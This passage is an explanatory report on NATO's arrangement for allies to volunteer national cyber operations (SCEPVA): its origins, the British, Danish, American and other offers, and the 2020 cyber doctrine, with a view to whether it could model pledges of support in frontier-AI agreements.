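# NATO's arrangement for allies to volunteer national cyber operations, and whether it could serve as a model for AI defence pledges

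## How allies lend forces to NATO, and where offensive cyber stood before 2016

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) is a military alliance of 32 states in Europe and North America. Since 2018 its members have been able to volunteer national cyber operations to NATO without handing over the people or software involved, under an arrangement called Sovereign Cyber Effects Provided Voluntarily by Allies (SCEPVA). The contributing ally runs the operation under its own chain of command and delivers only the result, known as a cyber effect, such as a two-hour shutdown of a radar network.

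The arrangement may also be relevant to agreements on AI. If some states agreed not to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, they might want protection from states that have it. Other states could voluntarily promise help that stays under their own national control. Whether SCEPVA is a useful model for such promises depends on how it works, and its unusual features are clear only in comparison with the ordinary way allies lend NATO their battalions, ships and aircraft.

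### Borrowed forces

According to NATO's public guide *Troop contributions*, the alliance has no military forces of its own, though it owns some specialised equipment: AWACS radar aircraft, a ground surveillance system and strategic communications gear. The soldiers in a "NATO force" belong to national armies, and their governments have to agree to send them.

The process starts in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, where every member has a seat. The Council decides by unanimity, without voting, as NATO's *North Atlantic Council (NAC)* explains, and each member keeps full sovereignty over its own decisions. One government can therefore block a common policy, and the majority cannot commit a government against its will.

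Once the Council agrees to an operation, military staff draft a concept that sets out the minimum forces it needs. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who has overall command, asks member governments for those forces. By tradition, SACEUR is an American officer who also heads US European Command. The US president appoints SACEUR, the Senate confirms the appointment and the Council approves it, according to NATO's *Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR)*.

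The list of required people and equipment then goes to national capitals. Governments make formal offers at a force generation conference, and each then sends a message detailing its contribution and any "caveats", or national restrictions on what its troops may do. NATO asks for as few caveats as possible and plans around the rest. According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2016), the United States, like every ally, transfers no forces until SACEUR requests them for a particular operation.

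What a government transfers at that point is authority over a unit, and only some of it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), the alliance's senior manual, distinguishes several grades:

- *Full command* covers every aspect of operations and administration. It exists only inside a national military, and no NATO commander ever has it.
- *Operational command* lets a NATO commander assign missions, deploy units and reassign forces.
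- *Operational control* lets the commander direct a unit on specific missions, usually with limits of function, time or place. It does not extend to splitting the unit up and using its parts separately.

If the Netherlands lends NATO a battalion under operational control, the NATO commander can order it to hold a bridge but cannot detach its engineers for a job elsewhere. A Dutch caveat might also rule out certain tasks. Within those limits, the battalion takes its orders from someone outside the Dutch army. NATO doctrine makes unity of command a principle of multinational operations, with operational control as the normal minimum. Where a single commander is not fully achievable, NATO relies on "clear coordination arrangements".

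Such cases had come up before anyone applied the idea to cyber operations. The provincial reconstruction teams in Afghanistan, which NATO and its partners phased out by the end of 2014, included civilians who answered to their own governments, but their soldiers served under NATO command, as is usual for forces that allies lend to NATO.

### Article 5

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, signed in 1949, is the alliance's central promise. An armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all, and each of the others must assist by taking "such action as it deems necessary". NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* recounts that European governments wanted the United States to send its armed forces automatically, but Washington would not pledge anything so specific. The treaty therefore lets each member decide what kind of help to give, and how much.

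The duty to assist applies when an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective action. The treaty sets no procedure for deciding whether these conditions are met. Each ally bears the duty individually, whereas a NATO operation needs consensus in the Council, so a government can meet its obligation with help that never passes through NATO's command structure.

Members have invoked Article 5 once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Among other measures, seven of NATO's own AWACS aircraft patrolled American skies until May 2002, with 830 crew members from 13 countries. This is a slightly awkward precedent for the strong protecting the weak, because the help went to the alliance's strongest member.

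### What a cyber operation involves

In an operation against, for example, the computer system that an enemy army uses to order fuel, the operators first look for a weakness, such as a flaw in the software or a clerk who opens attachments without thinking. They use it to get in, and then usually have to turn an ordinary user's access into an administrator's. If the system has no outside connection, someone may have to get physically close to a device. Before the operators produce the effect, they learn how the system works, build code that will do the intended thing to it, and estimate what else might break.

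The last step can be nearly instantaneous, while the earlier ones can be very slow. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations* (2020) attributes the delay to the complexity of the target, the need for intelligence and access, and the desire to achieve a specific effect with little collateral damage and to stay anonymous. When these factors matter, preparing a cyber operation can take significantly longer than using a conventional weapon. Preparation can be quick when they don't, as with a denial-of-service attack, which floods a public website with traffic until it stops responding and requires no access to internal systems.

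Unlike a tank, a cyber tool can also become useless once the enemy learns of the software flaw it exploits, because the enemy can then repair that flaw. Code left behind on a target may also give the victim something to copy. NATO warns that disclosure can compromise later operations, and that an adversary can re-engineer a captured tool and use it against other targets or its originator. A government with a good way into a foreign network therefore has reason to keep it secret, even from allies.

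Outsiders, including the victim, find it hard to tell spying from attack when they discover an intruder early, because the first steps are much the same. Pernik (2018), in *Preparing for Cyber Conflict*, a comparison of five European countries' military cyber organisations, separates operations by their purpose. Intelligence operations break into networks to collect information. Offensive operations project power, often by starting a controlled chain of consequences that reaches weapons, supply or command systems in the physical world. Defensive operations protect one's own or friendly networks. But Pernik also cites a NATO staff paper from March 2018 that lists "operational preparation of the environment", which means getting into position for later action, under both intelligence and offensive operations.

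Defensive operations can also extend beyond the defender's own networks. NATO defines a defensive cyberspace operation as action in or through cyberspace to preserve its side's freedom to use it, and an offensive one as action that projects power to create effects which achieve military objectives. Neither definition specifies whose network the action takes place in. As Pernik points out, defenders may operate inside an adversary's systems, or a third party's, to stop a threat. A team that disables a foreign server to halt an attack coming from it is conducting a defensive operation under this usage.

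NATO's doctrine names ten effects that cyber operations can have. Five describe protective work on systems under attack (secure, isolate, contain, neutralise, recover), and the other five describe actions against an opponent. The examples here are illustrations, not recorded operations.

| Effect | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degrade | Reduce access to an asset, or its performance, normally to a specified level | A supply database answers at a tenth of its usual speed |
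| Disrupt | Deny an asset completely for a period, normally with set start and stop times | An air-defence radar feed goes dark from 02:00 to 04:00 |
| Destroy | Deny an asset completely and beyond repair | Malicious code ruins the controllers of a military power plant |
| Manipulate | Control or change an adversary's information or systems | False coordinates send a convoy to the wrong depot |
| Exfiltrate | Obtain information through unauthorised access | Operators copy a headquarters' deployment plans |

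The first three effects differ in degree and duration. Disruption is total degradation for a limited time, and destruction is total degradation that is permanent. Exfiltration fits the list badly, because Pernik would class it as intelligence collection, whose purpose she contrasts with achieving cyber effects. NATO's broader definition matters in practice because an ally that offered "effects" in this sense might be offering the product of its spying.

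A commander who asks for a bridge to be bombed can mark out the area likely to be damaged, but a cyber effect can spread from one router or device to many places because military and civilian networks share equipment and depend on each other. NATO concedes that this spread is difficult to estimate.

### Before 2016: defence at NATO, offence in the capitals

In 2007, three years after Estonia joined NATO, hostile cyber operations, most of them from Russian territory, hit targets across the country. Government lawyers could not readily say whether Russia had used force unlawfully, or whether this was an armed attack that could bring Article 5 into play, according to Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, a survey of how states apply the law on resort to force. The war between Russia and Georgia a year later raised separate questions about cyber operations during an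 armed conflict.

Lawyers agreed fairly quickly that the United Nations Charter's ban on the use of force covers cyber operations. A group of experts convened by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-affiliated research centre, began work in 2009 and reached this conclusion unanimously in the *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2013. A UN group of government experts that included all five permanent members of the Security Council came to the same view.

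It is harder to say which cyber operations amount to force. Schmitt and Pakkam find that every state that has addressed the question looks at an operation's consequences, not its means. States widely agree that substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects is enough, but much of what cyber operations do is milder. Under NATO's later cyber doctrine, a temporary denial of service would generally not amount to force unless it was used to enable a conventional attack.

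At their summit in Wales in September 2014, NATO's political leaders made cyber defence part of collective defence. In the *Wales Summit Declaration*, they accepted that international law applies in cyberspace and that a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. The Council would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether a cyberattack called for Article 5. NATO's practical role remained small. Its fundamental responsibility was to defend its own networks, and each ally had to develop the means to protect its national ones.

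*New NATO Cyber Defense Policy*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), found the policy unclear on key issues, including the threshold for invoking Article 5, and described it as a new stage in the militarisation of cyberspace. Sorin Ducaru, a senior NATO official, defended the lack of a threshold in Breaking Defense's *NATO Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014). He argued that Article 5 was never meant to have one, that governments invoke it by political decision, and that the one time they did so was for an event the founders had never imagined. The treaty's text supports him, since it sets no threshold for conventional attacks either. As a result, neither an ally under cyberattack in 2014 nor its attacker could be sure in advance what the other allies would do, and much of deterrence rests on the attacker's uncertainty.

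The declaration's two paragraphs on cyber defence do not mention offensive operations. Those were a national matter, and the United States was well ahead. Armed forces had begun building cyber capabilities in the 1990s, by Pernik's account, and US Cyber Command, the first full military command of its kind, reached an initial operating capability in 2010. Other allies' capabilities before 2016 are much less certain. By the end of 2018 Pernik could name a good number of allies that had offensive capabilities or were developing them, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Estonia, but that is weak evidence of what any of them could do three years earlier.

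Her list does show that several countries kept such capabilities in military intelligence services, and that some, including the United States and Britain, also had them in civilian signals intelligence agencies. To lend such a unit in the ordinary way, a government would have had to place part of a spy service, and its knowledge of which networks it had entered and how, under a foreign officer's operational control. Allies began looking for another way after they recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations in 2016.

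### Positive and negative assurances

In diplomacy, a positive security assurance is a promise to help a state if it is attacked or threatened. Article 5 is an unusually strong one because it is a treaty obligation that every member owes to every other. A negative security assurance is a promise not to attack or threaten a state. The founding documents of the Partnership for Peace, NATO's cooperation programme with non-members, contain a general version of this promise, in which participants undertake not to threaten or use force against any state's territory or independence.

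A state that agreed not to develop frontier AI (a restraining state) might give up a means of defending its networks, while states that have frontier AI or can direct its use (AI-capable states) kept a means of attacking them. The restraining state could reasonably want a positive assurance that an AI-capable state would come to its defence. It might also want a negative assurance that this protector would not attack it, since the protector would be able to.

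## From 2016 to 2019: the agreement and the first national offers

At the Warsaw summit in July 2016, NATO's leaders recognised cyberspace as a domain of operations, alongside land, sea and air. A domain is somewhere NATO expects to fight, so it needs plans, trained staff and a commander who answers for it. Until then, the alliance's practical job in cyberspace had been to guard its own networks. Campaign planners now had to treat networks roughly as they treated airspace, where allies could supply bombers as well as air defences. In *NATO advances in its new operational domain* (2018), Sorin Ducaru, who had a leading role in NATO's cyber policy until November 2017, describes the Warsaw decision as the opening for national cyber contributions to NATO operations.

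The allies took two more years to settle the terms, and Britain made the first offer before they had agreed on any.

### Principles, then a procedure

In February 2017 defence ministers approved a three-year plan called the "Roadmap to Implement Cyberspace as a Domain of Operations". NATO keeps the document internal, according to *What Is NATO Really Doing in Cyberspace?* (Lewis, 2019), by a US Air Force colonel who helped to carry out the plan. The two halves of NATO's military structure divided the work. Allied Command Transformation handled policy and doctrine, while Allied Command Operations, which SACEUR heads, had to build a working capability.

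The ministers met again in November 2017 and agreed that NATO could bring members' national cyber capabilities into its missions. At the press conference, a reporter asked whether any ally had offered offensive capabilities that day. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, did not name one. According to NATO's transcript, he answered that ministers had agreed "the framework and the principles", and that each nation would decide what to contribute and when. The reporter also asked whether NATO's defence planners, who set targets for the forces each ally should acquire, would start requesting offensive cyber capabilities. Stoltenberg said it was too early to tell.

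Stoltenberg also compared the arrangement with the one for tanks, ships and aircraft, which allies also own. But a tank battalion on loan to NATO normally comes under a NATO commander's operational control, whereas he told the same reporters that cyber capabilities would remain under full national control.

The ministers' principles dealt with how NATO would take in a national contribution. Officials from the United States, Britain, Germany, Norway, Spain, Denmark and the Netherlands were separately drafting principles at the time on what would justify wider use of cyber weapons by their armed forces, according to Reuters (Ali (2018), *With an eye on Russia, U.S. pledges to use cyber capabilities*). CyberScoop, an American news site, reported on 30 November 2017 that the seven countries might finish by 2019.

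Neither the SCEPVA principles nor the procedure that followed them has been published. NATO's 2020 cyber doctrine cites the principles as PO(2017)0501 and the procedure, a "framework mechanism" from 2018, as MCM-0112-2018. The MCM number marks a memorandum of the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body, so PO(2017)0501 probably contains the political rules and MCM-0112-2018 the staff work. Officials have described the principles only in outline; Ducaru mentions NATO's defensive mandate, political oversight and compliance with international law. Outsiders learned how a commander's request leads to a cyber effect only from the 2020 doctrine, which describes the mechanism without reproducing either document.

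### The Brussels summit and the new centre

NATO's leaders endorsed the arrangement at their Brussels summit on 11 and 12 July 2018. In one sentence of the very long *Brussels Summit Declaration* (2018), they announced that they had agreed how to integrate "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" into operations and missions, "in the framework of strong political oversight". The acronym SCEPVA comes from the first quoted phrase.

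The word "offensive" does not appear in that sentence. In *Five good reasons for NATO's pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations*, a study of how the alliance handles members' cyber weapons, Jensen (2022) suggests that the awkward phrasing came from a hard negotiation. This is a guess, as Jensen more or less concedes, because no unclassified account of the talks exists. Stoltenberg's public remarks support it. When a reporter asked him in October 2018 whether NATO now had offensive cyber capabilities, he replied, according to NATO, "We call them national cyber capabilities."

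Klara Jordan, a cyber policy specialist at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the allies had resolved the tension between NATO's defensive purpose and the offensive cyber tools that several members had. That tension dated from at least 2013, when Britain announced that it was developing a military cyber capability that included the means to strike. Writing in The Cipher Brief, Jordan denied that the decision made NATO more aggressive, arguing that even defenders may have to act outside their own networks. She also doubted that commanders would ask for cyber effects very often, because each tool must be tailored to a particular system, which makes a conventional weapon more attractive in many cases.

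The leaders also decided at Brussels to set up a Cyberspace Operations Centre (CyOC) in Belgium. Defence ministers had approved the idea the previous November, in the same session as the SCEPVA principles. The centre opened on 31 August 2018 at SACEUR's headquarters in Mons, with staff drawn from elsewhere in the building. Major General Wolfgang Renner, the German air force officer in charge, expected to start with fewer than a hundred people. According to Breaking Defense, he told reporters in November 2018, "We are in the crawl phase."

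According to Lewis, who was its deputy director, the centre has three jobs: keeping a current picture of what is happening on the networks NATO depends on, planning the cyber side of operations, and managing how orders are carried out so that forces can keep using those networks. It also places liaison staff with the regional headquarters that run operations. Allies chose which of its posts to fill through a bidding process. A factsheet from NATO (2019) gave 2023 as the date the centre would be fully operational.

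Some observers had expected the centre to have more power. Before the summit, the Kosciuszko Institute, a Polish think tank, wrote in *2018 NATO Summit in cyber context* that the centre would be among those responsible for "operational control" of the cyber means that allies volunteered. SCEPVA would then have looked much like ordinary force generation, with a NATO officer directing national teams on particular missions. The centre received no such authority. By the end of the year, *Offense as the New Defense*, a policy brief from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, had concluded that the centre would coordinate operations but not oversee them.

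Allies began rehearsing the arrangement almost at once. NATO's main cyber defence exercise, Cyber Coalition, involved more than 700 people in 2018 and included integrating a cyber effect that one ally had volunteered, according to an article in the alliance's own magazine (NATO, 2019).

### Why NATO did not buy its own tools or borrow national units

Instead of adopting SCEPVA, NATO could have built its own offensive cyber capability, just as it acquired its own AWACS aircraft for airborne surveillance. Or allies could have placed national cyber units under a NATO commander, as they do with battalions. The negotiating record is closed, so the reasons for rejecting these options have to come from officials' public explanations and later analysis.

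NATO's official position ruled out an offensive cyber capability of its own. Renner told a conference in November 2018 that NATO "will not perform offensive cyberspace operations". Breaking Defense then drafted a longer statement, which NATO officials revised and approved. According to that statement, the policy resulted from the consensus of all 29 members at the time and the alliance's "defensive mindset".

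NATO's defensive mandate cannot fully explain why it had no cyber arsenal of its own, since national aircraft under NATO command bombed Yugoslavia in 1999. Politics probably mattered more. Ali reports that malware was a sensitive subject in Europe, where democratic governments did not want to be seen using the methods of authoritarian ones. A NATO arsenal would have required every member to endorse those methods, including members that had no such tools and may not have wanted any.

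Ducaru offers the more practical reason that NATO also relies on its members for forces in the other domains. This is a decent argument against NATO buying cyber weapons, but not against it commanding the people who use them, because NATO does command national forces in the other domains.

The main argument against borrowing units is secrecy. Ducaru explains the focus on effects by saying that most cyber tools are "unique and discrete", and Jensen explains what this means for an alliance. A commander who directs several nations' forces needs to know which weapons they will use, on what targets and when, so that they don't interfere with each other. Allies can share these details about an air strike without making the bomb less effective, but sharing as much about a cyber operation could reveal the flaw it depends on.

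Operational control would also have let SACEUR decide when to give up an ally's source of intelligence. Suppose SACEUR had such control over a Danish team with a hidden way into an enemy's air-defence network. SACEUR might order the team to shut the network down when Danish intelligence would have preferred to keep listening for another year. The attack would probably alert the enemy, who would close the gap and end the listening. Jensen suggests that this conflict is one reason the United States kept a single officer in charge of both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), its signals intelligence service. That officer can weigh the attack against the lost intelligence with full knowledge of both. A NATO commander would have had to make the same choice about other countries' spying with much less information.

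A government that provides effects instead of units can keep its methods secret, roughly as it already does when it shares intelligence. Jensen gives the example of a warning that an enemy ship will sail at midnight. An ally can pass this on without revealing whether it came from an informant or a broken code, much as Britain in the Second World War disguised what it had learned from German Enigma messages as the work of spies. Under SCEPVA, the ally can similarly promise that a radar will be off between two and four without explaining how. A lasting objection to the arrangement has been that this tells too little to the pilots who have to fly past that radar.

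The secrecy argument is strong for tailored operations but rather weak for crude ones. Jensen points out that some offensive tools are probably adapted from commercial or criminal malware. Allies could in principle share those tools, and perhaps even put the teams that use them under NATO command, with little risk to their intelligence services. They seem not to have made this distinction. The limited public evidence, some of it from American operations against Islamic State, suggests that governments classify ordinary tools almost as heavily as their best ones, and that coalitions have trouble coordinating the use of even the ordinary ones.

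Allies can plan jointly and still keep national control. The United States, Britain and France each decide alone whether to use their nuclear weapons, but other allies know in general terms what those weapons are and what they do. Since 1966 NATO has had a Nuclear Planning Group to discuss them. Jensen judges that NATO coordinates its members' offensive cyber capabilities less than their nuclear weapons. The allies could have copied the nuclear model, keeping national control while sharing general knowledge of what capabilities exist, but they chose to share less.

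SACEUR has no authority to order an offensive cyber operation in that role, but also commands American forces in Europe. Breaking Defense's interpretation is that SACEUR could order one as an American commander. This would be an American operation that NATO helped to coordinate, and the option is open only to a commander whose own country can carry out such operations.

### The British and Danish offers

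Britain's defence secretary, Sir Michael Fallon, made the first public offer in a speech on 27 June 2017 at Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the Media* (2017), a daily summary of press coverage, gives the date. Most newspapers led with his warning that an online attack could bring a response by air, land, sea or cyber. His offer to NATO, which The Independent's *Petya cyber attack* reported, was quoted less. Fallon said Britain had honed its techniques against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria and was ready to be "one of the first Nato members to publicly offer such support". The full sentence, which Ducaru reproduces, offered the support for NATO operations "as and when required".

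The sentence fairly clearly referred to offensive cyber operations, though it does not use the word "offensive". Fallon credited British cyber attacks with helping to save lives in the battle for Mosul, and a government article in the New Statesman the same year called the offer "offensive cyber support". The capability belonged largely to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which Jensen describes as responsible for offensive operations. When Britain made the offer, NATO had not yet agreed how to receive this kind of work from an intelligence service.

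Britain then pressed others to follow. A senior Pentagon official, Katie Wheelbarger, later described the American offer as part of a British-led push.

Denmark made its offer in 2018, in plainer language than any other ally used. Jensen recounts that the defence ministry said it was willing to provide "cyber weapons" and "offensive cyber effects", terms that NATO itself avoided. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service develops these capabilities and conducts the operations. Denmark had particular reasons to want cyber operations included in NATO's planning. Jensen calls NATO's coordination of military means the bedrock of strategy for some small members, including Denmark. In 2004, Denmark gave up its submarines and land-based air defences to concentrate on forces it could send abroad with allies.

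Stoltenberg confirmed on 3 October 2018 that Britain and Denmark had already made offers, and said he expected more. He also acknowledged in passing that people often called these contributions "offensive cyber", according to NATO's transcript.

### The American offer and the chemical weapons watchdog

The United States made its offer at a meeting of NATO defence ministers in Brussels on 4 October 2018. That day the Dutch and British governments revealed that officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, had tried in April to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Dutch had caught four of them with their equipment and expelled them. The OPCW was then investigating the nerve agent poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. Dutch officials did not know whether the hacking attempt was connected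 to that case.

The Dutch released photographs of the alleged agents and briefed the assembled ministers. Jim Mattis, the US defense secretary, then told reporters that the United States, "like the United Kingdom, Denmark, the Netherlands, Estonia", would provide "national cyber contributions to help NATO fight in this important domain". He would not describe the capabilities on offer, according to AFP's *US to make cyber capabilities available to NATO* (2018). He added, "We are ready today to provide cyber support to our allies," according to Stars and Stripes, the US military newspaper.

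The order of events suggests that the offer was not a response to the Russian operation. Wheelbarger had told journalists travelling with Mattis about the plan before the ministers met, and their reports appeared on 3 October. She did tell them that the plan "sends a message primarily aimed at Russia", and the Dutch disclosure reinforced that message.

Wheelbarger, who briefed the press, was more specific than Mattis, whose announcement used the softer word "contributions". She said the United States would conduct both offensive and defensive operations for NATO allies while keeping control of its own personnel and capabilities, according to the Associated Press (Baldor (2018), in *U.S. to offer cyberwar capabilities to NATO allies*). The country was, she said, "prepared to offer NATO its cyber capabilities if asked".

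The forces belonged to US Cyber Command, which had developed inside the NSA's headquarters and shared its commander. In *Sharing is Caring*, a commentary from the time, Herr and Schneider found the offer notable because Washington had treated its cyber tools as strategic assets to share with very few partners, mostly the English-speaking countries with which it also shared signals intelligence. Now the Pentagon was talking about at least some of these tools much as it would about conventional weapons. The month before the offer, it had published a more aggressive cyber strategy, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules on using cyber weapons (Stars and Stripes, 2018).

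Nobody at the meeting proposed using the newly offered capabilities against Russia. Mattis wanted the Kremlin held to account but did not think this had to mean "tit for tat on cyber". When a reporter asked Stoltenberg whether Russia's conduct justified offensive action, he pointed instead to how the Dutch and British had caught the operation, stopped it and published the evidence. He refused to discuss when NATO might use its members' cyber capabilities. His one example of their value was the campaign against Islamic State, in which individual allies, rather than NATO, had used them to suppress propaganda and disrupt communications.

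### The Netherlands and Estonia

The Netherlands and Estonia made their offers public in the same month, as Pernik records, and Stoltenberg thanked "several more Allies" on 4 October. Reports from the time describe both the Dutch and Estonian offers as including offensive capabilities.

The Dutch set up a Defence Cyber Command in 2014, and their 2018 defence white paper promised more money for defensive and offensive activity, according to *A Transatlantic Dialogue on Military Cyber Operations* (Chesney, Smeets and Kaminska, 2019), the report of an expert workshop in Amsterdam. The Netherlands wanted offensive capabilities largely for deterrence. On the day of the announcements, it also showed that its intelligence services could catch Russian officers in the act, which gave an adversary better evidence of Dutch competence than the offer did.

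Estonia is a more puzzling case. It created its cyber command only in 2018, mainly to bring scattered organisations together and improve the country's defences. The workshop participants understood Estonia to have committed both defensive and offensive capabilities to NATO, yet its cybersecurity strategy for 2019 to 2022 listed the development of cyberattack capabilities as a goal. Estonia may have had something modest to offer already and wanted more, or its offer may have been partly a promise of future capabilities. NATO's public procedures gave outsiders no way to tell these possibilities apart.

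None of the reported statements identified who at home would have to approve an actual operation. The table lists each country's general rule on using military force abroad and the body likely to carry out the operation. It includes Germany, which made its offer in 2019.

| Ally | Public offer | Body with the capability | Who decides on military force abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 27 June 2017 | GCHQ, with the armed forces | Ministers; the law requires no vote in Parliament |
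| Denmark | 2018 | Danish Defence Intelligence Service | Parliament must consent to force against a foreign state, except in defence against an attack on Denmark or its forces |
| Netherlands | October 2018 | Defence Cyber Command | The government, which must inform parliament before deploying forces to uphold the international legal order |
| Estonia | October 2018 | Cyber command of the Defence Forces | Parliament decides on using the Defence Forces to meet international obligations |
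| United States | 4 October 2018 | US Cyber Command | The president, who can delegate the authority |
| Germany | 2019 | Cyber and Information Domain Service | Parliament must consent to armed deployments abroad |

Legislators wrote most of these rules with soldiers in mind. An operator at a desk in Copenhagen who switches off a foreign server has not deployed anywhere, and whether the operation amounts to military force depends on what it does. An open parliamentary debate might warn the target, but if no vote was needed, a minister could approve in private an operation that another ally's parliament would have had to discuss. NATO's agreement did not remove these differences, which made the arrangement easier to join but also means that allies could take very different amounts of time to honour offers made in nearly identical words.

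### Germany, and the count of nine

Germany joined at a meeting of defence ministers in Brussels in 2019. Its defence minister, Ursula von der Leyen, told allies that just as Germany provided land, air and naval forces, it could now provide cyber capabilities "within the national and legal framework that we have". SecurityWeek's *Germany to Let NATO Use its Cyber Skills* reports that the offer included "offensive elements". Her statement came closest to stating a condition of all those the ministers published. She did not say what German law would allow, which was a substantial omission because Germany's parliament guards its control over the armed forces.

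By August 2019, the number of allies offering national cyber operations had reached nine. Group Captain Neale Dewar, by then deputy director of the Cyberspace Operations Centre, listed the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Estonia, Norway, Germany, France, Denmark and Lithuania in an interview for CyberScoop's *NATO cyber-operations center will be leaning on its members for offensive hacks*. In February, Lewis had named five countries as examples, so Dewar's list added Norway, Germany, France and Lithuania. His list is the best public count for the year, but it comes from a single interview and does not show what any of the nine had offered.

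France took part even though it guarded its independence in cyber matters more than most allies. Chesney and colleagues describe its preference for not naming attackers publicly, partly to keep its choice of response open and partly to maintain some distance from American and NATO thinking. Its military cyber command, created in January 2017, was responsible for offensive operations and reported directly to the head of the armed forces. France would have found it hard to accept a scheme that put those operators under a NATO commander, but under SCEPVA it provided only results, and only when it chose to.

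Dewar's list included six of the seven states that had been drafting principles on cyber weapons in 2017. Spain, the seventh, was missing, although it had a military cyber command and had disclosed that it was developing offensive capabilities. Italy and Turkey, which also had cyber commands, were missing too. In 2022, Jensen counted at least 16 members that had offensive capabilities or were trying to get them. That count is later than Dewar's list, but it suggests that many allies with some capability had not volunteered it, or had not done so publicly.

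### What an offer commits a state to

The Brussels declaration that endorsed SCEPVA also launched the NATO Readiness Initiative for conventional forces. Under it, allies would offer an additional 30 major warships, 30 heavy or medium battalions and 30 combat air squadrons, all ready within 30 days or less. Missile defence, like SCEPVA, depended on voluntary national contributions, but the leaders were fairly concrete about it too, naming Romania, Turkey, Spain and Poland as the countries where the main American assets were.

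No government that offered cyber operations stated how many it would carry out, against what kinds of target, or how soon after a request. NATO set no total for allies to reach. By contrast, the Cyber Defence Pledge, which the leaders had adopted at Warsaw to improve their national networks, had common benchmarks, and allies assessed themselves against these every year.

Some of this vagueness was unavoidable. A government can promise a battalion within 30 days because the battalion exists and can be used in many places, but it cannot sensibly promise to disable an unspecified network that quickly, since the work may take much longer and depends on access it may not have. If allies published a list of targets, the owners would also know what to repair. But allies did not publicly make even the promises that would have revealed no secrets, such as a deadline for answering a request or a minimum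 number of trained staff to handle them.

The wording of the offers leaves the decision with the contributing ally. Britain's support would come "as and when required", America's "if asked", and Germany's within its legal framework. NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence, an accredited research body, later described the contributions as voluntary and decided case by case, with no transfer of capabilities, forces or command authority (C2COE's *Not a Flaw, but by Design* (2026)). An outsider can infer at most that the government will consider a request, so a government that does so and then declines has broken no promise.

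Governments still thought the announcements were worth making, mainly as a deterrent. An adversary planning to attack Lithuania would now have to consider that American or British operators might respond on NATO's behalf. Herr and Schneider noted that moving troops to eastern Europe is slow and expensive, which is partly why adversaries take it seriously. A cyber promise takes effect at once and costs far less, but they warned that an adversary may doubt it for that reason, especially when it cannot see the capabilities behind the promise.

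A public offer also puts some pressure on the government that makes it. A minister who had publicly volunteered cyber support in Brussels would find it embarrassing to refuse a request in a serious crisis, particularly if other allies knew about the refusal. That pressure is hard to measure, and secrecy weakens it, because NATO would have little means of checking a government's claim that it had no access to the target. Dewar acknowledged in August 2019 that the centre was still working out how to pool the capabilities that, by his count, nine governments had already offered.

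## The 2020 doctrine: how a request becomes a cyber effect

On 29 January 2020, five months after Dewar's interview, NATO issued AJP-3.20, the *Allied Joint Doctrine for Cyberspace Operations*. It is the fullest public account of how a volunteered cyber effect fits into a NATO operation. In outline, a commander's planners list the effects they want, and the Cyberspace Operations Centre (CyOC) checks them. NATO and the contributing ally then run separate approval processes for the target in parallel. The ally plans and carries out the cyber operation, while NATO coordinates it with the rest of the NATO operation and judges whether it worked.

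NATO largely leaves out of the doctrine how an ally comes to volunteer, and refers readers to its unpublished 2018 framework. Because the doctrine is guidance for officers, it shows how NATO expects the process to run, which may differ from what happens in a crisis.

### Still the current edition

A Ukrainian Ministry of Defence catalogue of NATO standards still listed the January 2020 edition of AJP-3.20 as in force in August 2026. A revision is under way, according to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press report on a 2026 survey of allies' legal positions. Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu wrote the survey for the Tallinn research centre that convened the *Tallinn Manual* experts. They want the revision to build on the positions that allies have published, mostly since 2020.

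The manuals that AJP-3.20 depends on have changed more than AJP-3.20 itself. AJP-3.20 takes its authority from AJP-3, the manual on conducting operations, and relies on AJP-5 for the planning sequence. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), the new edition of AJP-3, added multi-domain operations, which combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. NATO lists no changes to volunteered cyber effects in that edition. A new edition of AJP-5, NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), followed in June 2026.

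Some terms in the 2020 cyber doctrine are out of date. For example, NATO now uses "engagement space management" instead of "battlespace management". The arrangement itself seems unchanged, since C2COE described it in May 2026 in much the same way as the doctrine does.

### When an operation needs a volunteer

Under NATO's cyber doctrine, the contributing nation retains "any form of command or control" over the forces involved (p. 11). A NATO commander therefore lacks even operational control, which is the least a commander would normally have over a borrowed battalion.

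An operation needs a volunteer if it reaches beyond NATO's own networks and those NATO has permission to enter. Under paragraph 2.18, this holds whether the purpose is defensive or offensive. Suppose someone is flooding a NATO headquarters with traffic from a rented server in another country. NATO's staff can block the traffic and repair the damage on their own side, but they would have to find an ally willing to switch off the server. SCEPVA covers this kind of defence, although people often describe it as NATO's way of obtaining offensive cyber operations.

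Paragraph 2.23 requires all offensive operations to go through SCEPVA, and paragraph 3.8 generally allows them only as part of an operation or mission that the North Atlantic Council has approved. Any exception needs the Council's express approval. Because the Council works by consensus, a member with no cyber forces could block an operation in which others were ready to use theirs. But once the Council has approved an operation, no published rule requires it to approve each cyber effect separately.

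These limits apply to what allies do for NATO. Under paragraph 3.14, states keep their right of individual and collective self-defence, so an ally could carry out the same cyber operation on its own authority, outside SCEPVA.

NATO can also use the mechanism in missions below the level of armed conflict. For these missions, paragraph 3.16 requires the Council to consider whether a cyber effect would be legitimate and who has the authority for it.

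### A request for forty minutes

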